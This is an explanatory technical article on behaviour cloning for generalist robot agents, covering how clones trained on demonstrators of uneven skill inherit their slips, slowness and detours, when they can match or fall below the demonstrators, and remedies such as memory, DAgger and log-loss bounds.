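# What behaviour-cloned generalist agents inherit from flawed demonstrators

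## Behaviour cloning and demonstrations of uneven quality

Behaviour cloning is a machine learning method that trains a model on recordings of a task until it can predict, at each moment, which action came next. The model then does the task by taking the actions it predicts. The person or program whose actions were recorded is called the demonstrator. The method needs no formula for scoring success and no practice runs, which makes it attractive where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), behaviour cloning has become the core of foundation models for the physical world, and these models need countless demonstrations of many tasks to generalise.

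Such large sets of recordings come from demonstrators of unequal skill. A model trained on them may repeat the demonstrators' mistakes, do worse than any of them, or do better than all of them. The outcome depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or habitual, and on the method for choosing an action from the model's predictions.

### Episodes, policies and returns

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. For example, a robot arm might have to place a square nut on a rod. At every step the world is in some state, which includes the positions of the arm and the nut and how slippery the nut is. The robot receives only an observation of that state, such as camera images and its joint angles. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. The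 robot then takes an action, such as a small movement of the gripper, after which the state changes and the robot receives a new observation. The history is everything the robot has observed and done so far in the episode.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the history h and the task g. People have policies in this sense too. An operator who closes the gripper too early one time in fifty has a policy that gives this error a probability of 2%.

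To judge a policy, we need a reward, a number for each step that measures progress on the task. The total reward in an episode is its return. (Some papers, such as *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), give later rewards less weight, but the plain total is enough for short tasks.) Since the same policy can do well in one episode and badly in the next, we should judge it by its expected return, the average over many episodes. If the return is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the success rate.

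### The training objective

Behaviour cloning cuts the recordings into pairs, each consisting of the history up to some step and the action that followed. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to maximise

Σ log π(a | h, g)

with the sum running over every recorded step. Gao and colleagues write the same objective as a loss to minimise, with a minus sign in front and an average in place of the sum. The logarithm makes the scoring lopsided. A model that gave the demonstrated action a probability of 0.98 scores −0.02 at that step. At a probability of 0.25 it scores −1.39, and at 0.01 it scores −4.6. A good total therefore requires some probability on everything the demonstrators did, including what they did rarely. The policy that comes out of this training is a clone.

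The behaviour-cloning formula has no reward term. It maximises agreement with the recorded actions, so a fumbled nut counts as much as a clean insertion. Reinforcement learning, which trains agents using rewards, instead maximises expected return. Other methods also take outcomes into account. Return conditioning trains a model to predict actions given the return that followed, and offline reinforcement learning uses recorded rewards to work out which actions led to higher returns.

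Behaviour cloning usually gives every step equal weight, so a slow demonstration counts for more than a quick one. *AWLS* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing behaviour cloning as treating all demonstrations uniformly. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, measured the effect on the square-nut task, where an inexperienced operator's demonstration lasted 1.93 times as long as an experienced one's. In a data set with equal numbers of demonstrations from each group, the inexperienced operators supplied 66% of the training sequences.

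Quartey (2026) stresses in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that a cloned agent responds to new observations as it acts rather than replaying a recording. If a nut is in a slightly different place, the agent reaches for it slightly differently. How well it responds depends on whether its inputs distinguish the situations that call for different actions.

### What the history adds

The simplest clone uses only the current observation. A sequence model instead predicts the next item in a series from the items before it. Language models do this with words, and Zhu describes robot policies that do it with movements represented as discrete tokens. The usual architecture is the transformer, a neural network that can use any earlier item to predict the next one.

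History helps partly because observations are incomplete. The arm may now hide an object that was in the camera's view two seconds ago. Past movements also show how the environment responds, such as how much a drawer sticks. Zhu notes that history can stay useful for this reason even when the robot observes the full physical state. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that demonstrators may not act on the current observation alone, and that their past actions, the course of the episode and even the control device can influence what they do. A model without the history has to treat some actions as random even though the operator had a reason for them.

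Mandlekar and colleagues compared a clone that saw only the current observation with one that used a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. In a simulated task where two arms move a hammer from a closed container to a bin, the recurrent network raised success from 17.3% to 71.3% on data from one experienced operator. On the square-nut task, it raised success only from 78.7% to 84.0% with one experienced operator, but from 52.7% to 78.0% with six operators of varying skill. These are the best results from each training run, so they overstate how well both models typically do. One possible reason for the larger gain with six operators is that earlier observations help the network predict which operator's habits the next action will follow, though the comparison does not isolate this effect.

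A recurrent network does not always improve performance. On the study's hardest task, assembling a frame and hanging a wrench on it, the recurrent network lowered the success rate from 29.3% to 19.3% when the policy received exact object positions, but raised it from 20.0% to 67.3% when the policy received camera images.

### Why generalist agents train on mixed data

A generalist agent is a single model that carries out many different tasks with one set of weights. The g in π(a | h, g) makes this possible because it lets the same policy give different actions for "fold the shirt" and "take out the trash". According to Zhu, one limit of learning directly from demonstrations is that a broadly capable policy needs examples from a wide range of environments, tasks, robot bodies and behaviours. No single expert can record all of that, so developers pool demonstrations from many people and programs.

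Demonstrators differ in skill, and the differences typically show up as long episodes, noisy movements and missed grasps. Mandlekar and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations per task from each of six operators, of whom two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. Guo and colleagues later compared clones trained on the two strongest operators with clones trained on the two weakest. On the square-nut task, with a limit of 25 seconds, the weaker pair's data set had to be 1.55 times as large to give the same success rate, so it took about 62 of the weaker pair's demonstrations to match 40 from the stronger pair. On an easier task, moving a can between bins, the factor was 1.88.

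Programs that supply demonstrations vary even more in skill. For two of their tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent, saved copies of it at regular intervals and recorded 300 episodes from each copy, so the data set mixed episodes from early, poor versions with episodes from late, good ones. Gao and colleagues describe AutoRT, a system that proposes tasks for robots in unfamiliar rooms and chooses how to collect each episode. Human operators succeeded in 82% of their episodes, hand-written scripts in 21%, and RT-2, a learned policy, in fewer than 5%.

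Developers also keep failures on purpose. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained a generalist robot model on failed episodes, on successful episodes with many mistakes, and on recordings of the model's predecessors. One motive is coverage, meaning how often the data contain the situations, actions or returns that a policy needs. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) argues that human-collected robot demonstrations consist largely of competent behaviour, and that collecting more of them does little to add the awkward situations a robot must get out of. A developer might therefore want some mistakes in the data, although the paper's remedy is to stage the aftermath of a mistake without an operator having to make one.

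Bad demonstrations are hard to filter out. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) reports that sorting by hand is slow and error-prone, and that even experts can struggle to tell which demonstrations are unreliable. In its example, an operator may manage to pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but the spoon is prone to slip when a robot copies the move. The demonstration is flawed partly because it doesn't suit the robot imitating it, and the recording alone may not reveal this.

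### What "better than the data" means

Brown and colleagues open with the common view that an imitator's performance is typically "upper-bounded by the performance of the demonstrator". This bound is clear enough for one demonstrator of steady skill, but for a pool of demonstrators it could be measured in at least four ways. Suppose two people record the same number of rounds of a game with a top score of 100, and one averages 60 points and the other 40.

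| Yardstick | What it is | Score in the game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average demonstrator | Mean return over all recorded episodes | 50 |
| Best demonstrator | Highest expected return of any one demonstrator | 60 |
| Best recorded episode | Highest return of any single episode in the data | 85, say |
| Optimal policy | Highest expected return that any policy can reach | 95, say |

Someone could report any of three different results as "better than the data". A clone that averages 55 beats the average demonstrator but not the best one. One that averages 70 beats both demonstrators but not their best round. One that averages 90 beats every round in the data but still falls short of the optimal policy.

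Published papers use different rows of the table. Brown and colleagues say a policy surpasses the demonstrator when its expected return exceeds the mean return of the demonstrations, and they apply a separate, stricter test for whether it beats the best single demonstration. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) require the model's expected reward to exceed that of the best expert who produced the data.

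The best recorded episode is an odd benchmark for a policy, because the policy's average return is then compared with a maximum. That maximum reflects luck as well as skill, and it tends to rise as the demonstrators record more episodes. In a task with only pass or fail outcomes, a single recorded success already has the highest possible return, so no policy can beat it.

A generalist agent can have a higher average score than any of its demonstrators without outperforming the best of them on any single task. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that converses equally well about cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, and so exceeds any one of the people who wrote its training text. Similarly, if one operator folds laundry successfully 90% of the time and makes coffee successfully 10% of the time, and a second has the opposite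 record, each averages 50%. A model that matched the better operator on each task would average 90%. A claim that a generalist agent has surpassed its demonstrators therefore means little without a task-by-task comparison.

All four measures also depend on what counts toward the return. When Guo and colleagues scored the same clones with a time limit of 100 seconds instead of 25, the exchange rate on the square-nut task fell from 1.55 to 1.11. With 100 demonstrations each, success rose from 35% to 52% for clones of the weaker operators, but only from 55% to 57% for clones of the stronger ones. Most of the weaker operators' apparent lack of skill was slowness, which the shorter limit had counted as failure. Slowness did not explain most of it on the can task, where the exchange rate fell only from 1.88 to 1.61.

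### A task with 20 steps

An invented task with 20 steps lets us calculate these differences exactly. Each step offers four actions, only one of which is right, and the task succeeds only if all 20 actions are right. The return is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

On a test, a wrong tick at question 3 does not change question 4. In physical tasks, mistakes usually do affect what comes next, since a robot that fails to grasp a nut may move it somewhere new. Using a test as the example therefore separates the harm of a wrong action from the harm of ending up in an unfamiliar situation.

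Two demonstrators, A and B, each record half the episodes. All episodes are the same length, so each also supplies half the steps. Both know the right action at every step, but both sometimes slip, making a random mistake that they would not usually repeat in the same situation. A slips on 2% of steps and B on 10%, and a slip at one step doesn't change the chance of a slip at the next.

An episode succeeds only if it contains no slips. A completes each step without a slip with probability 0.98, so it completes all 20 with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.668, and 66.8% of its episodes succeed. For B, the same calculation gives 0.90²⁰ = 0.122, or 12.2%.

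## Why a faithful clone repeats its demonstrators' mistakes

Suppose we train a clone on unlimited recorded episodes from A and B. The training objective scores the clone on how well it predicts what the two demonstrators did, including their slips, so the policy with the highest possible score slips as often as they do. This limits how well a clone can perform when it samples its actions, picking each one at random with the probability that the model gives it.

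### Why the best prediction is a mixture

Taken together, A and B choose the right action on 94% of steps. For simplicity, we can lump the three wrong actions into one and consider a model that cannot tell who is acting. If the model gives the right action a probability of 0.94, its average score per step is

0.94 × log 0.94 + 0.06 × log 0.06 = −0.227

A more skilful policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.99 scores lower, at −0.286, because the small gain on the right actions does not make up for the large penalty on the slips. A probability of 0.90 also scores lower, at −0.237.

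The same holds for any number of actions. Let q(a) be the fraction of recorded steps with history h on which the demonstrators took action a. On those steps, a policy π has an average score of

Σ q(a) log π(a | h) = Σ q(a) log q(a) − D

Both sums run over the actions, and D = Σ q(a) log [q(a) / π(a | h)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π is from q. It is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. The first term does not depend on the policy, so the score is highest when π equals q. Log loss is this score with its sign reversed, so the policy with the lowest log loss takes each action exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

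When several people supplied the data, those frequencies are a mixture of their policies:

π(a | h) = Σ wᵢ(h) πᵢ(a | h)

Here πᵢ is demonstrator i's policy, and wᵢ(h) is the share of recorded steps with history h that came from that demonstrator.

Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from such a mixture cannot beat the best demonstrator if all the weights are equal. An expected reward is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities, so the mixture's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The proof assumes unlimited data and a learner that can represent any policy. It also assumes that the demonstrators all face the same inputs, that every input has some chance of appearing in training, and that each demonstrator is equally likely to have responded to any given input. Finally, it treats each decision separately,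 so an action earns a reward but does not change which inputs come next.

For generalist agents, the assumption of equal weights is the most likely to fail. The laundry and coffee operators from the previous section each succeed 90% of the time at one chore and 10% at the other. If both record equal amounts of both chores, a faithful clone succeeds half the time at each. If each records only the chore they do well, all the weight for that chore goes to the better operator, and the clone averages 90%. Zhang and colleagues allow for this case. On each chore, however, the clone still only matches the success rate of the person who demonstrated it.

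### From single steps to whole episodes

The clone of A and B is right on 94% of steps, halfway between A's 98% and B's 90%. Its success rate over a whole episode depends on whether it has a memory.

A clone without memory has a 6% chance of slipping at every step, so it completes the 20-step task 0.94²⁰ = 29.0% of the time. The demonstrators' average is (66.8% + 12.2%) / 2 = 39.5%. The clone does 10.5 points worse even though it slips as often as they do, an average of 1.2 times per episode. B makes 2.0 slips per episode and A only 0.4, so most of the demonstrators' slips fall in B's episodes, and many of A's have none. The clone's slips are spread evenly over all episodes, so more episodes contain at least one, which is enough to fail the task.

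A clone that reads the history can use the earlier actions as evidence of who is acting. Before the first action, A and B are equally likely. After ten correct actions in a row, the probability that A is acting is, by Bayes' rule, 0.98¹⁰ / (0.98¹⁰ + 0.90¹⁰) = 0.70, and the clone's chance of slipping on the next action is 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.4%.

| History so far | Weight on A | Chance of a slip at the next step |
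| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 6.0% |
| One slip, at step 1 | 17% | 8.7% |
| 10 right actions | 70% | 4.4% |
| 19 right actions | 83% | 3.3% |

The clone succeeds 39.5% of the time, exactly the demonstrators' average. This is the product of its chances of a right action at each step of a clean episode, from 94.0% at the first step to 96.7% at the last. The two rates match because the probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a clone that matches the data at every step also produces each whole episode as often as it appears in the data. Half of its episodes look like A's and half like B's. Its expected return is therefore the demonstrators' average, weighted by how many episodes each recorded, and cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. This version of the result allows actions to affect later situations, but it requires that the demonstrators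 started from the same situations and acted only on information that the clone also has.

At the start, the clone has no information about whether to act like A or B, so its own random draws decide. If it slips at step 1, the weight on B rises to 83% and further slips become more likely. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes the general mechanism, in which a sequence model treats its own past actions as evidence about hidden facts. In its example, a language model samples the sentence "Cheeseburgers are on the menu" and then continues as if the sentence were evidence of what the restaurant serves. This mechanism does no harm on average in the 20-step task, because the only hidden fact there is whose habits to follow. It can do harm when it leads the model to a false conclusion about other hidden facts, such as what a restaurant serves or what is inside a closed drawer.

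Memory helps in the 20-step task only because the observation hides earlier slips. A theorem in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) shows that, under mild conditions, a policy doesn't need memory if the state contains everything that the reward depends on. For every policy that uses the history, there is another that uses only the current state, takes each action in each state just as often on average, and so earns the same expected return. This holds even for data sets in which different policies recorded different episodes. Success in the 20-step task depends on whether there has been a slip, which the clone without memory cannot see. If we add a light that comes on at the first slip, a clone that sees only the step number and the light will also succeed 39.5% of the time, because its chance of slipping while the light is off falls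 from 6.0% to 3.3% in the same way.

These calculations describe an ideal clone. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove that a transformer trained on finite data approaches a similar ideal, which is the expert's policy averaged over the hidden information, given the history so far. The error depends on the size of the model class, the amount of data and how much the expert's behaviour differs from that of the policy that collected the histories. The proof assumes that the transformer can represent this averaged policy. In their setting the hidden information is about the environment rather than who is acting, but the averaging has the same form.

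Evidence from chess suggests that trained sequence models infer a player's skill from the moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games, which listed moves but not ratings. A linear classifier trained on the larger model's internal activations then distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for one trained on the activations of a network with random weights.

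The model also played worse after bad moves. In games against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, it scored 69.6% from the normal starting position, counting a draw as half a win. When each game began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7%, and the classifier labelled 99.4% of such games as low-skill. Unfamiliar positions could also explain this drop. To test whether the model had more ability than it was using, Karvonen took the average difference between its activations in strong and weak players' games and added it to the activations during play. The score after random openings rose to 43.2%, while the score from the normal position rose only to 72.3%. Much of the lost strength was therefore still available to the model, which fits the explanation that it was predicting weak players' moves.

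### What a clone does with different flaws

A and B differ only in how often they slip, and each slips equally often in every situation. Real demonstrators are less uniform. An operator might, for example, move the arm smoothly between bins but fumble every insertion. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a method for learning from people of unknown skill, therefore uses one number for each demonstrator's overall skill and a separate score for how good an action is in its situation. A faithful clone reproduces flaws of every kind, but their effects on its performance differ.

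Slips are the mildest case. The clone makes them about as often as the demonstrators did, but the right action usually remains the most probable one, so always choosing the most probable action would avoid most slips. A shared mistake is a wrong action that most demonstrators usually take in the same situation, such as gripping a mug by a part of the rim that slides out of the gripper. The clone will usually grip the mug there too. More recordings from the same people do not help, because most of them will show the same mistake.

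A clone of slow demonstrators can complete the task but takes too long. Pauses are a special case, because a clone without memory copies their average length but not their pattern. Suppose an operator always waits two seconds before closing the gripper, on a robot that records 20 actions a second. The data then contain 40 steps of holding still for each step of closing, and the observations at all these steps are almost the same. The clone therefore closes the gripper with a probability of 1 in 41 at every step. Its pauses still average two seconds, but about 14% of them last more than four. Laroche and colleagues use a similar example to show that two policies can take the same actions equally often and still produce episodes of very different lengths. A clone that sees how long the arm has been still can learn to wait two seconds each time.

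A detour is a stretch of unnecessary movement in an episode that still succeeds. The clone inherits the wasted time, but it may also learn from the recording how to get back on course from places that an efficient operator never visits.

Demonstrators can also harm a clone when none of them makes a mistake. If one operator steers the arm to the left of an obstacle and another steers it to the right, both complete the task. A clone with access to the history can stay on the side where it started, but one without memory may sample a move left and then a move right. A model that outputs only a single average action would steer straight into the obstacle. According to Guo and colleagues, Gandhi and colleagues found that adding demonstrations could raise or lower success depending on which operator had recorded them.

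Finally, some demonstrations pursue the wrong goal, perhaps skilfully. Mandlekar and colleagues built a data set for the can task with one successful and one failed recording from each starting position, so a faithful clone should succeed half the time. Their clone without memory succeeded 64.0% of the time and their recurrent clone 70.0%, but each figure comes from the best of 40 tests per training run, with 50 episodes per test. If the tests were independent, a clone with a true success rate of 50% would score about 65% in its best test by chance. The results are therefore not strong evidence that the clones had learned to prefer the right goal.

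### How untrained people's errors differ from random noise

Researchers often create flawed demonstrations by adding random actions to an expert's policy. The result resembles A and B, with mistakes scattered evenly over the task. In two studies, people with no training in robotics made more structured errors.

*Demonstration Sidetracks* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) analysed recordings of 40 passers-by in a university building, who each used a game controller to make a robot arm pick up a jar of toppings and pour some onto ice cream. They had up to three minutes to practise and then a single attempt, and 33 of them succeeded. Two robotics experts replayed the attempts in simulation and labelled four kinds of inefficient behaviour, or "sidetracks": exploration, mistakes, pauses of at least a second, and back-and-forth movements to line the arm up with a target. A third expert checked the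 labels. Sidetracks took up about 48% of the recorded time. An average attempt contained 14 of them, and 62.5% of attempts had at least three of the four kinds.

The paper argues that these behaviours cluster at particular times and places, but its evidence for both has problems. On timing, 59% of the mistakes and 52% of the exploration happened within four seconds of a change of sub-task. But the task had six such changes, and an average attempt lasted 84 seconds. If the window extends four seconds to either side of each change, it covers up to 48 seconds, or 57% of the attempt, so we would expect similar figures from errors spread evenly over time. On place, 73% of the lining-up movements began and ended within 10 centimetres of a jar or the cup, but the experts had defined these movements partly as ones that bring the arm closer to its target.

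The clearest pattern comes from the controller. People controlled only one direction or rotation at a time on 75% of the steps in which the arm was moving. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the mental effort of steering in several directions at once. A person who wants to move the arm diagonally will therefore move it sideways, then up. Because this habit comes from the controls, it appears in nearly everyone's recordings and doesn't average out over many people as random noise would. A faithful clone would move in the same staircase pattern, even though a robot can easily move in several directions at once.

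Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, tested how much such errors harm a clone. They collected a data set called Layman V1.0, with 1,200 demonstrations by 15 people who steered a real or simulated robot arm by tilting a phone. They distinguished detours that end in success from attempts that fail. For comparison, they added deliberate errors, such as picking up a spoon efficiently and then throwing it on the table, which an expert made in the simulated tasks. They then trained recurrent clones on expert demonstrations alone, or on sets in which flawed demonstrations replaced 20% of the expert ones.

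| Simulated task | Expert only | 20% detours | 20% failures | 20% deliberate errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifting a cube | 99% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| Moving a can | 69% | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Square nut | 57% | 25% | 23% | 45% |

The mixture result predicts that a clone should lose about a fifth of its successes if a fifth of its demonstrations aim at the wrong goal. Deliberate errors had almost exactly this effect on two of the tasks, where the predicted drops were from 99% to 79% and from 57% to 46%. Detours lowered success far more than the mixture result predicts. Every demonstration with a detour completed the task, so a perfectly faithful clone with enough time should have lost nothing, yet success on the square-nut task fell by more than half. On the real robot, detours cut success at picking up a spoon from 100% to zero.

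So the clones did more than repeat the mistakes in their data. This may be because erratic movements are hard to learn from a few dozen examples, and a badly fitted clone can drift into situations missing from the demonstrations. It may also be partly because the experts and lay users had incompatible strategies, and moved differently even when neither was making an error. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

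### What a weaker operator's demonstration is worth

Guo and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by comparing the groups of operators before mixing their demonstrations. They call the exchange rates from the previous section, such as 1.55 on the square-nut task, data multiples. To calculate that one, they trained clones on 12 to 100 demonstrations from each group separately and plotted the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. Each group's results fell roughly on a straight line. The researchers fitted parallel lines to the two groups and measured the horizontal distance between them. A distance of 0.44 on a natural-log scale means that the weaker group needs e^0.44 = 1.55 times as many demonstrations for the same success rate.

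The 95% confidence interval for this multiple is 1.39 to 1.73. Using a single figure is a simplification, because the lines for data that included the inexperienced operators were slightly flatter than the line for the experienced ones. If that difference is real, the multiple grows by about 31% between the smallest and the largest data sets.

The square-nut multiple shrank under a longer time limit because the clones had inherited their operators' slowness. Guo and colleagues found that, in episodes where the robot held the nut in one continuous grasp, clones of the inexperienced operators took 1.95 times as long from grasp to success as clones of the experienced ones. The ratio for the operators was 1.74. Pauses were only a small part of the operators' slowness, since removing nearly motionless steps reduced the ratio of their average recording lengths only from 1.93 to 1.81. The clones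 also inherited fumbling. The inexperienced operators had to grasp the nut again in 19% of their demonstrations, and their clones did so in 27% of episodes. For the experienced operators and their clones, the figures were 2% and 9%.

Clones of the inexperienced operators were slower on the can task too, but most of their extra failures there persisted when they had more time.

Even on the square-nut task, inherited flaws explain only some of the failures. All of the experienced operators' demonstrations finished within 25 seconds, as did 87 of the 100 from the inexperienced operators, so perfectly faithful clones would succeed about 100% and 87% of the time within that limit. With 100 demonstrations, the clones actually succeeded 55% and 35% of the time. Most of the failures must therefore come from imperfect imitation, which the mixture result leaves out because it assumes unlimited data.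 Guo and colleagues narrowed the shortfall with a better model, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in stages. The diffusion clones succeeded 75% and 62% of the time within 25 seconds. Within 100 seconds, the inexperienced operators' clones did almost as well as the experienced operators', succeeding 75% of the time compared with 76%.

A data set split evenly between experienced and inexperienced operators had to be 13% larger (95% interval 6% to 21%) than the separate results for the two groups would predict. At a multiple of 1.55, an inexperienced operator's demonstration is worth 1/1.55 = 0.65 of an experienced operator's. The average demonstration in the mixed set would then be worth 0.82, and the set would have to be 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as large as one from experienced operators alone. The 13% is relative to that predicted size.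 It barely changed at any time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, so extra time did not remove the excess. On the can task, the excess was 9%.

With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds, replacing half of the inexperienced operators' demonstrations with stronger ones lowered the clones' success rate from 52% to 47%. The interval for this five-point drop is one to nine points, and the drop did not appear with only 24 demonstrations.

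The difference in the operators' speeds is a more likely cause of the excess than the length of the inexperienced operators' recordings. Those longer recordings gave them most of the training sequences in the mixed set, but when the researchers retrained the clones with every demonstration counting equally, the excess hardly changed (14%, compared with 15% under the usual method in the same experiment). Guo and colleagues cite an argument by Shi and colleagues that operators who work at different speeds give different actions for the same input, which destabilises training. The clones' short memory may have made this worse, because they cleared their record of earlier steps every half second and so had little evidence of whose pace they were following. A longer memory might let a clone keep to one operator's pace for a whole episode, much as the history-reading clone in the 20-step task settles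 into A's or B's habits.

The effect of mixing operators depends heavily on who they are. Guo and colleagues also trained clones on each pairing of one experienced and one inexperienced operator. With 100 demonstrations, two of the four pairings needed about 30% more data than the groups' separate values predicted, one needed about 5% more, and one needed 15% less. Mixing could reduce success even when both operators were experienced. With 40 demonstrations, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for clones of one experienced operator as for clones of both. The study covers only four operators and two simulated tasks, and its clones received exact object positions instead of camera images. Its confidence intervals reflect variation between training runs and not between people, so the extra data needed could be very different with other operators.

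Weaker demonstrations that a team already has can still be useful. When Guo and colleagues added inexperienced operators' demonstrations to an equal number from experienced operators, success rose at all four data sizes they compared. On the square-nut task with the 25-second limit, 40 extra demonstrations from the inexperienced operators helped about as much as 18 from the experienced ones. Recording new demonstrations with inexperienced operators is harder to justify, because each takes almost twice as long to make. By the study's estimate, it would save money only if they earned less than about a quarter of the experienced operators' hourly pay.

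## How a clone can do worse than every demonstrator

A perfect clone gets its demonstrators' average return, so it cannot do worse than the weakest of them. A real clone can do worse because a small error may lead it into situations that no demonstrator recorded, or because the demonstrators may have relied on information that it never receives. Some models also blend two good actions into a bad one. Demonstrators' slips cause a different problem, because a clone may match the people it copies and still need an enormous number of recordings to learn what they were trying to do.

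### How small errors compound

So far, a wrong action in the 20-step task has not affected later steps. Suppose instead that it moves the arm somewhere no recording covers, and the clone then gets every later step wrong. The demonstrator never errs, and the clone has a 1% chance of erring at each step until its first mistake. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the clone would average 0.2 mistakes per episode. Because they do, it averages 2.0. In a 40-step version of the task it averages 7.2, so doubling the length multiplies the mistakes by 3.7.

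Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that such damage grows at most with the square of the episode length. Let T be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone departs from the demonstrator's action at step t, measured in the situations that the demonstrator visits, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. Until its first departure, the clone is in the same situations as the demonstrator, so the chance that the first departure comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps can cost at most 1. The clone's extra cost is therefore at most

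Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε

Some tasks reach this rate of growth, but the pass-or-fail version of the 20-step task does not, because the first mistake already fails the whole episode. The clone would succeed 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% of the time whether or not its errors compounded. Compounding does harm in tasks where a single mistake would not by itself cause failure.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It starts with ordinary cloning. The clone then performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. These labelled situations are added to the original recordings, a new clone trains on all the data, and the cycle repeats.

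To see why this helps, imagine that the clone acts for the first few steps and the expert then takes over. Let u be the most extra loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Each extra step under the clone's control adds at most u times its error rate at that step, so the total extra loss is at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in the situations the clone itself reaches, which are the ones DAgger trains it on. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. If a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

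Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Their clones predicted a human expert's steering from the image on the screen. Training on more laps of expert driving did not reduce falls, because the laps were similar and showed little about how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each about one lap long, the kart never fell off.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of its actions exactly. The ordinary clone often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings had no examples of getting past an obstacle from right beside it. Clones trained with DAgger learned to get past obstacles from there, and covered about 3,000 units of a stage on average, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

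### Why longer episodes need not be harder

The quadratic bound looks like a general argument against cloning long tasks. But according to Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that cloning with log loss can escape any explicit dependence on episode length. Their result measures how much the clone's episodes differ from the expert's using the squared Hellinger distance,

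D = ½ Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

where the sum runs over all possible episodes τ, and P and Q are the probabilities that the expert and the clone give to each. D is 0 if the two behave identically and 1 if they have no episode in common. Let Π be the set of policies that the model can represent, which must include the expert's, and let n be the number of recorded episodes. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, D is at most a constant times log(|Π|/δ) / n.

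The number of steps does not appear because log loss, summed over an episode, scores the whole sequence of choices at once. For a deterministic expert, a small D also means that the clone rarely departs from the expert. If the clone would repeat all the expert's actions in a given episode with probability x, that episode adds 1 − √x to D, weighted by how often it occurs. Since 1 − √x is at least (1 − x)/2, the share of episodes in which the clone ever departs is at most 2D. Each such episode can lose at most R, the highest possible return, so the total loss is at most 2RD.

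This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Here the error rate falls as episodes get longer, because each recording supplies more steps to learn from. When departures are rare and don't cluster, ε is about p/T, so T²ε is about Tp. That matches Rp in a task with a reward of up to 1 at every step, where R = T. In a pass-or-fail task, R is 1 at any length.

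Length can still matter indirectly through the size of Π. If the model has to learn a separate choice among four actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ possible policies, and log |Π| doubles when the number of steps doubles. If every policy in Π applies the same rule at each step, log |Π| doesn't grow this way.

The condition that Π contains the expert's policy is hard to meet. The kart clones were linear functions of the pixels in a shrunken image, so they probably could not reproduce a human driver's steering however many laps they were trained on. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that such mismatches are common, since robots and people differ in what they perceive and how they can move. A learner that cannot copy the expert perfectly will make some mistakes, and it must interact with the environment to find out which ones lead to bad results. Even when the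 model can represent a deterministic expert, labelling the states the learner itself visits can be more efficient than cloning. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) describes a version of DAgger that collects one label per round and outperforms cloning with the same number of labelled states.

### Continuous actions

A clone choosing among four buttons can match the expert exactly, but a clone controlling a robot arm can only come close, because the arm's movements are real numbers. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that coming close may not be enough, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially with or without the expert at the controls. They constructed tasks in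 which a smooth, deterministic clone's error during execution exceeds the best achievable error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. As an illustration, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grew by 10% per step would exceed a metre after 100 steps.

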